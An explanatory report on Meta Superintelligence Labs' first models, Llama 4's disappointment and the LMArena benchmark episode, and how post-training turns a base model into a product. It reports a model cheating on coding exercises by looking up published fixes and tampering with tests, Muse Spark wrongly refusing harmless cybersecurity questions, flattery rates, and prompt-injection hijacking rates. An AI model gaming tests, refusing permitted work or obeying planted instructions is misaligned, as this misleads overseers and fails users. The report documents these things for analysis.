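# Meta Superintelligence Labs' first models, delivered internally in January 2026

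## What did Meta announce at Davos, and who had built the models?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence organisation of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta set it up in mid-2025, when its AI models trailed those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and put Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old start-up founder, in charge. On 21 January 2026 Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the lab had delivered its first high-profile AI models inside the company that month. Meta released the lab's first public model, Muse Spark, on 8 April.

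Bosworth was speaking to journalists at a briefing in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Dastin quoted him the same day in the Reuters article *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*. Bosworth called the models "very good" and said of the team, "They're basically six months into the work, not quite even." The technology was not yet finished. Talking about AI development in general, he said there was "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" before a company has a model that is "usable internally and by consumers".

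Bosworth did not name the models or give their size, test scores or release date, which left outsiders almost no way to check the praise. News outlets had reported in December that Meta was working on a text model code-named Avocado, due in the first quarter of 2026, and an image and video model code-named Mango. Bosworth did not say whether the lab's delivered models included either one. The Decoder's *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months* also noted that he shared no specifics about what the models could do.

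On the same Wednesday, Alex Heath, who writes the technology newsletter Sources, interviewed Bosworth before a live audience at Brunswick Home, another venue on the fringe of the forum. Much of the conversation was about cuts. Bosworth explained that Meta's virtual-reality division had laid off a tenth of its staff because headset sales had grown more slowly than the company hoped, Heath (2026) reported in *Why Meta did its big metaverse layoffs*. In *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model*, Heath wrote that the first new model under Wang had become available inside Meta that month and that Bosworth called the initial feedback "tremendous". Heath added in a social media post, which Gairola (2026) picked up in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*, that employees had only just got access, that Meta planned a release in the first half of 2026, and that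 people inside the company were still discussing whether and how to make the model open.

The two accounts of Bosworth's remarks that day differ on how many models there were. Reuters refers to "models" throughout, while Heath refers to one. Bosworth's quoted words don't settle it, because the "they" who were six months into the work are the team, and the remark on post-training concerns "the model" in general. The plural is the Reuters reporter's paraphrase. It may well be right, since a lab can finish a text model and an image model, or several sizes of one model, in the same month. Or Bosworth may have been speaking loosely.

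"Delivered internally" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the researchers who train models had handed one over to the product teams, or that ordinary employees could use it. Heath's version suggests the second. But Bosworth had just told reporters that the technology was unfinished and that a model needs post-training even to be usable internally, so any model employees were trying in January was presumably still rough.

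In January, the only evidence of the models' quality came from two Meta executives, who had good reason to be hopeful. Bosworth summarised the employees' feedback in one adjective, and no outside tester had seen the model. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was less enthusiastic. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 28 January, he told investors he expected the first models to be "good" but thought it more important that they would show "the rapid trajectory that we're on". When Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked for more detail on the lab's progress, Zuckerberg replied that "some of the early indicators look positive" and that he had nothing else "particularly concrete to share". Executives tend to be careful on earnings calls, so the change from "very good" to "good" may mean little.

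### The vocabulary

The systems Bosworth discussed are mostly large language models, the technology behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's older Llama family. Such a model consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts little by little during training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that training. The model processes very large amounts of text, images or other data and learns to predict parts of it, such as the next word in a sentence. Developers are not yet training it to be helpful.

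Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant. If you ask it a question, it may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into something people can use. Developers train the model to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools such as web search, and refuse harmful requests. Bosworth said this work still had to be done.

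A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that developers use to compare models. Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a model, but Bosworth did not show one at Davos.

Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines. Meta's Llama was an open-weight model, and the press generally calls it "open source". A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and everyone else uses it through the maker's apps and services. Heath wrote that Meta was debating whether to make the new model open-weight or keep it closed.

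A frontier model is one of the most generally capable models of its time. The standard keeps rising, so a model at the frontier in January can be well behind it by summer. The new lab's stated purpose was to reach the frontier, but Bosworth did not claim at Davos that it had.

### How Meta assembled the lab

Speaking later to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Bosworth gave his account of why Meta started over. He said that AI had been one of many bets for Zuckerberg until Llama 4, the generation of models that Meta released in April 2025, was a public disappointment. After that, he said, AI was "foundational to the entire company". Zuckerberg "went founder mode", by which Bosworth meant that he took a single-minded personal interest in getting computing power and researchers.

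Meta first tried to fix the problem with an ordinary reorganization. On 27 May 2025 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, split the company's AI staff into a products team under Connor Hayes and a unit named AGI Foundations under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.) Barely two weeks later, Zuckerberg went outside the company for a leader.

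On 12 June Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Wang, who had co-founded the company in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scale supplied human labour for developing AI. According to O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, it first paid workers to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs so that self-driving cars would learn to recognise them, and later prepared training data and ran tests for language models. Scale said its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as Meta.

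The money bought Meta 49% of Scale, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake carried no votes. Scale stayed independent, with Wang on its board, and promised to do more business with Meta. A small group of other Scale employees moved to Meta with him. O'Brien compared the deal with earlier ones in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon had hired the leaders of AI start-ups without formally buying the companies. Those precedents help explain why Meta paid $14.3 billion, which is a lot for a minority stake with no say in the business. A good part of the money was plainly for Wang.

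Wang was an unusual choice because he had built Scale, a company that served AI researchers, but was not a veteran researcher himself. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) described the appointment as a bet that an outsider's urgency could succeed where Meta's established AI organisation had struggled. Zuckerberg presented this background as a strength. In the memo that created the lab, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, he wrote that Scale had been involved in developing almost all the leading models in the industry.

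Zuckerberg sent that memo to staff on 30 June 2025. It announced a single organisation for all of Meta's work on large AI models: the teams behind Llama, the product teams, the long-established research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor in AI companies and former head of the software site GitHub, joined to lead the organisation with him and to run products and applied research. Zuckerberg's broad aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone", where superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. His nearer target was to "get to the frontier in the next year or so". Work on Llama would continue in parallel, so the new lab did not have to maintain the existing products while it started afresh.

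Going by the date of the memo, Bosworth's "not quite" six months was a slight understatement, since the organisation was nearly seven months old by 21 January. On 8 April, The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) quoted Wang as saying that Meta had rebuilt its AI systems from scratch nine months before, which implies a start in early July. Bosworth may have been counting from when most of the new researchers had arrived. A few weeks make little difference, though the point of his remark was how fast the team had been.

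The memo also named eleven new researchers and engineers. Seven had helped to create OpenAI's models, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, who soon became the lab's chief scientist. Zuckerberg credited several with work on reasoning models, a type Meta had not yet released. Three had led or done post-training at OpenAI or Google, while the memo listed only one, Jack Rae, as a pretraining specialist. Meta had hired the group largely for post-training, the stage that Bosworth said was still to come.

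### Recruiting and pay

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, reported that he had contacted hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs by email and WhatsApp, hoping to form a team of about 50. Some candidates were put off because they worried that nobody could tell who was in charge of what after so many restructurings, and some because they found "superintelligence" too vague a goal. Zuckerberg also tried to buy companies, including Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When that purchase failed, he hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

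Much about the pay Meta offered is still disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that compares the press reports, Bosworth told employees that Meta had offered some people that sum, but as total compensation. He said that Meta was hiring for "a small number of leadership roles" and that those people commanded a premium. Wired magazine reported that the largest packages were worth $300 million over four years, but Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this false.

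Press reports gave figures for some individual researchers. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Japan Times, put the pay package of Ruoming Pang, the former head of Apple's AI models team, at more than $200 million over several years. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cited press reports of $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, and of an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that might have come to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called the report about Tulloch "inaccurate and ridiculous". Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who came from OpenAI's Zurich office, called talk of a $100 million sign-on bonus "fake news".

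The headline sums need some discounting, because much of each package was Meta stock. The company typically tied this stock to performance and paid it out over a longer period than usual. A recruit who left early might forfeit part of it, and a fall in the share price would shrink the rest. Even so, the packages far exceeded ordinary pay at Meta. Fortune (2025) put the top base salary for research engineers at $440,000, with stock and bonuses that could double or triple the total, to about $1.3 million a year at most. Pang's package comes to $40 million a year if spread over five years.

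### The units, and who trained the models

In August 2025 Meta reorganised its AI division again. Huang reported the plan in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, citing people familiar with it, and Wang then described it in an email to employees. The plan divided the whole organisation into four units. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* listed their tasks and leaders from the leaked email.

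| Unit | Work | Leaders in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Training and scaling Meta's largest models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist |
| Products and Applied Research | Putting the models into Meta's consumer products | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Chips, data centres and other infrastructure | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel |

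TBD stands for "to be determined", a placeholder that stuck. Wang argued in the memo that Meta had to "organize around the key areas" superintelligence depended on: research, product and infrastructure. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* quotes the line from Bloomberg.

In *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) spoke to Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group, who expected the new team to need "a period of acclimation" before it could produce more competitive models. If the January models were as good as Bosworth said, that period was short. Mike Proulx of Forrester, another research firm, was not worried by the upheaval and thought changes of direction were to be expected.

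In October Wang cut roughly 600 of the organisation's several thousand jobs. In a memo obtained by Axios (*Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations*, 2025), he told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. Wang encouraged those who lost their jobs to apply for others at Meta, and the company expected most of them to find one.

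TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. It had already recruited Tulloch, who had not accepted Meta's offer as of August, and had just hired Ananya Kumar, a research scientist from OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) noted that many of the highly paid recruits worked in the lab. A week later, in the third-quarter results that Meta (2025) published on 29 October, Zuckerberg said the organisation was "off to a great start".

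Bosworth credited Meta Superintelligence Labs as a whole, which included thousands of people, many of whom had been at Meta for years. But Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) described TBD Lab as the unit developing Meta's latest large language models, and under the August plan it was responsible for training the largest models. TBD Lab, Wang's own small group, therefore very probably built any text model that employees received in January, using machines that the infrastructure unit supplied. It is harder to tell from this evidence who built any image or video model.

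### A "tremendously chaotic year"

Bosworth described 2025 that way at the Reuters briefing, explaining that Meta had been building the lab and its infrastructure and securing electrical power all at once. He said the company was beginning to see favourable returns on those bets.

Meta's capital expenditure rose to $72.22 billion in 2025, and on the January earnings call its finance chief, Susan Li, forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for 2026. Li also said that Meta was still short of computing capacity because demand inside the company had grown faster than supply, and that the shortage would probably last for much of the year. During the shortage, the lab has to compete with Meta's advertising business for chips to train its models.

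Bosworth's list left out the staff, who also had a chaotic year. Meta reorganized their part of the company in May, June and August 2025, and some of them lost their jobs in October. By the time of the Davos meeting, LeCun, who had co-founded FAIR more than a decade earlier, had left Meta and was calling Wang "young" and "inexperienced". Gairola also mentioned December reports that Wang felt "suffocated" by Zuckerberg's close oversight and had told colleagues it was slowing the project down.

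Meta reorganised again after the first models were delivered. In March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it created an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, a vice president from its virtual-reality division. The unit's task, according to an internal memo, was to build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". It works alongside Wang's lab, and Saba reports to Bosworth. Many observers saw the unit as a hedge by Zuckerberg to keep product work moving while Wang pursued longer-term research.

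## Why did Meta's technology chief call Llama 4 a disappointment?

While praising the new model at Davos, Bosworth told Heath that Llama 4, the previous generation, was a "disappointment", according to the post by Heath that Gairola reproduced. He complained that it "didn't have a point of view" and "wasn't amazing at anything". He seems to have meant that Meta never decided what the models should be best at, and that they ended up not excelling at anything.

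Meta had aimed much higher. When the company reported its quarterly results in January 2025, Zuckerberg said that the goal of Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also said that Meta's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were "looking good". He promised an "omni-model" that could handle several kinds of media, with "agentic capabilities" that would let it carry out tasks for people.

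### What Meta released in April 2025

On Saturday 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's blog post announcing them, gives each model's size as both total parameters (all the weights in the model) and active parameters (the weights it uses at any one moment).

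| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

The two sizes differ because Llama 4 was Meta's first model family with a "mixture of experts" design. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token uses all the parameters. In Maverick, every second layer instead contains 128 smaller networks, called experts, plus one shared expert. Each token goes to the shared expert and just one of the 128, so Maverick uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, or a little over 4%.

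This reduces the computation needed to run a model of this size, but it does not save memory, because the model may need any expert for the next token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's post, cites a note from the hosting company Cloudflare that even Scout's weights take up more than 200 gigabytes.

Meta used Behemoth mainly to teach the other two models. A language model usually learns to predict text from the word that actually came next. A teacher model can provide more information by estimating how likely each possible next word was. Meta trained Maverick on both, a technique called distillation, and credited it with large gains in quality. But Maverick learned from Behemoth before Behemoth had finished its own training.

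The release delivered only part of what Zuckerberg had promised in January. It included no reasoning model, and Meta claimed the top scores for Behemoth only among "non-reasoning models". The "omni-model" accepted text and images but produced only text and code. None of the benchmarks that *The Llama 4 Herd* reproduces from Meta's documentation measures agentic capabilities.

Llama 4 did improve on Llama 3. By Meta's own figures, the finished Maverick model scored 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the largest Llama 3 model scored 73.4. The two base models differed by only 1.3 points on the same test, but Maverick used about a twenty-fourth as many parameters per token as the older model, which used all 405 billion of its parameters. Pretraining had therefore produced a base model that was much more efficient but only roughly as capable, and few people using a chatbot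 would notice the difference in efficiency.

Outside testers came to a similar view. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same seven tests on every model. Maverick scored 49 points, just behind GPT-4o on 50 and DeepSeek's V3 on 53, and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had no marked weakness in any area and cost as little as a tenth as much as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group tracked at the time of release. By 2026 it had fallen to 160th of 248, level with a Chinese model of only 8 billion parameters. These results suggest that Maverick was competent and cheap but not exceptional at anything.

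Scout could still have stood out for its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens, up from 128,000 for Llama 3. The website Fiction.live tested whether models could follow the events of a long story and work out what each character knew. At 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to handle longer ones. But Scout failed this test well within the length it had trained on, so handling longer texts can't have been the main problem.

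Meta never released Behemoth. In mid-2025, Stratechery quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed its new flagship model, presumably Behemoth. Lockwood wrote in *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly, although the April post had said that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta was still offering Scout and Maverick for download in 2026 on its *Llama 4* page for developers, next to the newer Muse models.

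### The LMArena episode

Much of the damage to Llama 4's reputation came from a single score on LMArena, a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Meta's announcement said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417.

A visitor to LMArena types in any request and gets answers from two unnamed chatbots. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site records the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that simply counting wins would be unfair, since some chatbots face tougher opponents. The site therefore uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each chatbot has a hidden strength. If two chatbots have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ). The site calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores.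 Two chatbots can be compared even if they have never faced each other, provided that a chain of other matchups links them.

Maverick's score of 1417 put it second, just under Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. This was a remarkable result for an open-weight model, and it seemed to show that Zuckerberg's goal was within reach. Researchers then noticed a disclosure in Meta's own materials. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta said there that it had "optimized for conversationality" the version it sent to LMArena. That version was labeled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and was not available to download.

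Two days after the release, LMArena publicly rebuked Meta. It said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer than its opponents', with more formatting and many emoticons. The experimental version dropped from second place to fifth under LMArena's "style control" setting, which tries to discount length and formatting.

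LMArena then tested the version of Maverick that people could download, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd. *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The Decoder cautioned that neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly, so 32nd place sounds worse than it was. Even so, developers choosing a model had seen a score for a version they could not get, and Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

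Meta did not deny any of this. Spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the chat version "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement but had not told readers that the released model was a different one.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for images. LMArena let companies do this and withhold unflattering scores. They argued that this inflates results. If a company submits 27 equally good variants, each score will be a little too high or too low by chance, depending on who happened to vote. Publishing only the highest score will therefore probably overstate how good the model is.

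They tried this with models from the AI company Cohere, where several of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, though elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants.

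Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It added that the gap between the identical copies was within normal statistical error. That is true but hardly answers the complaint, which was that companies could benefit from that error. The point about new votes is better, because an advantage gained by luck fades as votes accumulate. Cohere competes with Meta, and Arena was defending its own product.

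The dispute matters less for Llama 4 than it may seem. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among them. If Arena's estimate is roughly right, luck explains very little of the gap between second and 32nd place. The gap more likely arose because Meta had tuned the experimental version to write in a way that voters liked, which is visible in the published contests.

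LMArena has changed its rules. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, it promised a public list of retired models and, from July, the release of all the votes behind the leaderboard. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a company that wants an early listing for a model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the listing if the two differ. It also marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and for the publication of every score. Arena adopted neither, so a company could still test 27 variants if the site had room for them.

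### The allegation about test sets

Soon after the release, a more serious accusation began to circulate online that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Benchmarks only work if the questions are new to the model, because a model that has seen them in training may simply repeat the answers.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied the accusation, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said users had noticed uneven quality because the companies hosting the models needed several days to set them up properly. Neither The Verge nor The Decoder reported any direct evidence for the accusation. The independent test results do not settle the question, because a model that had memorised a public benchmark would score well on it no matter who ran the test.

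In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him. He said the team had picked different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores.

LeCun described choosing the most flattering version of a model for each test. This is misleading, but it does not require anyone to train on the answers, and LeCun did not say in these remarks that anyone had. Some readers still took his remarks as confirmation of every allegation. His description matches what Meta had already admitted about LMArena. He spoke of "benchmarks" in the plural, which suggests that the practice went further, but he named no others.

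His position gives reasons both to trust and to doubt his account. He was one of the most senior scientists at Meta, so he was well placed to hear what had happened. But he had said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so much of what he knew was probably second-hand. He was also leaving unhappily and starting a company to pursue a rival approach. He told the Financial Times that large language models were a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence and that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled".

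LeCun also said that Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" afterwards and sidelined the whole generative AI group. In the following months, Zuckerberg put an outsider in charge of all Meta's AI work, which fits this account well.

### Why Llama 4 fell short

Meta's first explanation came from Al-Dahle, who said that hosting companies needed time. This had some merit, since small technical details can make a large difference to scores. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in a format it had been marking wrong, but the same correction raised Maverick's score by only one point. Al-Dahle had expected the trouble to pass within days, but Llama 4's reputation never recovered.

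Bosworth gave a fuller account in July 2026, when Kantrowitz asked him why Meta had no leading model despite its money and researchers. He said an AI lab needs some people building the current base model, others working on an improved version, and others looking for entirely new methods, all at the same time. To make Llama 3 as good as possible, Meta had "pulled forward all the future bets" and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". Meta therefore began Llama 4 without the exploratory research that other labs still had under way, and fell behind on reasoning and mixture of experts, among other things. Bosworth conceded that Meta's leaders had not noticed, because they "weren't focused enough on it".

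The record supports Bosworth on reasoning. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Meta had none ready seven months later, though Zuckerberg had said in January that its reasoning models were going well. The record supports him only partly on mixture of experts, because Meta did adopt the design for Llama 4. But this was Meta's first use of it, while DeepSeek's V3 already used it and scored higher. The trend before Llama 4 also fits. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), written in the week of the release, observed that the gaps between major Llama versions were growing and that fewer releases struck other developers as exceptional.

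Bosworth's account, which blames a shortage of research, is less convincing as a complete explanation. Meta's April post describes several new techniques in Llama 4, including the design for very long texts and a new reinforcement learning system that Meta said was about ten times more efficient. This suggests the lab hadn't run out of ideas. LeCun blames managers for ignoring research. He said that Meta's researchers had plenty of new ideas, "really cool stuff", but the product teams chose safe and proven ones. Both men had reason to prefer their own account, since LeCun had spent years leading research at Meta and Bosworth's explanation makes the failure a side effect of an earlier success. They may both be partly right, because a company can use up the research it trusts and neglect the rest.

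Pressure to release the models probably contributed too. The Verge cited a report by The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it did not meet the company's expectations, which had risen after DeepSeek's success. When someone asked why Meta had released it on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." The postponements suggest that Meta knew the models were weaker than it wanted, which may be why it was tempted to use a special version on LMArena. No one at Meta has confirmed that motive, and Bosworth did not mention the episode in his July explanation.

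None of this quite explains the lack of a "point of view". The closest thing to an explanation is Meta's statement, in its post, that the hardest part of Maverick's post-training was balancing images, reasoning and conversation. Meta presented the result as a "workhorse" for general use. A team that focuses on balance may well produce a model without great strengths or weaknesses, which is roughly what the independent tests found.

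## What work turns a newly trained model into a usable product?

Bosworth told reporters in Davos that a "tremendous amount of work" comes after training. As Dastin noted, he was describing AI development in general, and he did not say which stages Meta had finished by January. His term "post-training" can mean the stage of that name or everything that happens after training. He went on to talk about delivering a model that people can use, so he probably meant both.

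Meta has published little about how it finished its first model. Its main technical account is a blog post from 8 April, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a June report of more than 100 pages on Microsoft's reasoning model, explains the mechanics better and gives the actual settings. Labs differ in which stages they use and in what order, so Microsoft's recipe is only an example, and Meta's may differ.

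### Example answers and preferences

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and train the base model to predict those answers word by word. This is the same method as pretraining, with different text. Afterwards the model behaves more like an assistant.

But imitation can make a model worse at tasks the examples don't cover. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 40,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The Gemma model got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. The Qwen model declined less, probably because a larger Qwen model had written the solutions, so their style suited it better.

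Many requests have no single right answer, and people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a perfect one. In preference training, people or an AI judge therefore pick the better of two answers. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, typically with the same Bradley–Terry formula that LMArena uses to rank chatbots. They then adjust the main model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. A model can learn to please the judges without becoming more useful, a risk also raised by the version of Maverick that Meta tuned for LMArena.

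### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so developers don't have to rely on anyone's taste. Microsoft's model made up to 128 attempts at each problem. Microsoft used a program or an AI judge to compare final answers with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. It then calculated each attempt's "advantage", which is its score minus the average for that problem's attempts, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary). Training makes the words in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

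Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four attempts fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing. Microsoft therefore began with 16 attempts at each problem and dropped the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeeded.

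Much of the work goes into finding suitable problems. Microsoft processed millions of documents to assemble more than five million problems, mostly in mathematics and science. It rewrote most multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer. It also checked the answer keys for mistakes. When its strongest solver rarely reached the official answer, an AI judge compared that answer with the solver's most common one, without being told which was which. If the judge chose the solver's answer, Microsoft threw the problem out.

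This stage once needed little computing power compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of what it used for pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They add that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

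### Tools, refusals and the finished product

A model uses a tool by writing a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. To train this skill, Microsoft built exercises from real repairs to software on GitHub, starting with 102 million proposed code changes and producing 265,617 working exercises. In each one, the model gets a copy of the project from before the repair and has to fix the fault, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

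The model also cheated by looking up the published repair on the internet, searching the project's stored history for it, or tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Some cheating still got past these measures, so Microsoft used another language model to monitor the attempts.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, but it is hard to do this without making the model refuse harmless ones too. Microsoft trained one specialist model for helpfulness and safety, another for science and mathematics, and a third for programming and tools. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Meta has not said whether it used specialists, but it says that it filters the pretraining data, trains the model for safety and adds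 guardrails to the product. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also describes a "helpful-only" version without this safety training, which Meta used to measure what the model could do if it did not refuse.

The finished product combines the model with standing instructions, search and other tools, and filters against misuse. These additions can change the model's behaviour considerably. Muse Spark alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the default mode of the Meta AI app refused 30.3%. But the app's slower "thinking" mode was less prone to flattery than the model alone, with a rate of 50.1% against 62.9% in Meta's own test. Testing the model alone can't reveal all these effects, which is one reason product testing takes time.

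Meta tested successive versions of Muse Spark during training and gave early ones to a small percentage of users before the general release. Since the launch, it has monitored live traffic for problems that its tests missed and continued to work on the model itself. In one test, hidden instructions planted in a document or web page hijacked the April model 11.9% of the time and the July update 0.7%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Usage data is evidently valuable for this work, since the developer page for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a later version, lists a price of $1.25 per million input tokens, or $0.10 if the customer lets Meta use the data to improve its products.

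### How Meta compared its training recipes

Most of Meta's April post is about what it calls scaling, meaning how much the model improves as Meta uses more computing power for pretraining, reinforcement learning or answering a question. When Meta rebuilt its pretraining, it changed the model's design, the training method and the selection of data. To test whether the new recipe was better, it trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law to the results.

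A scaling law is a curve that predicts a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. Meta didn't publish its equation, but Microsoft's is a standard form:

*L* = *k* / *C*ᵅ + *E*

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *C* is the computing power used, and *E* is the error that more computing power can't remove. *k* and α are numbers chosen to fit the small models' results. Once Microsoft has this curve for an old recipe, it can work out how much computing power that recipe would have needed to match a new recipe's error. It divides that figure by the computing power the new recipe used and calls the result the efficiency gain.

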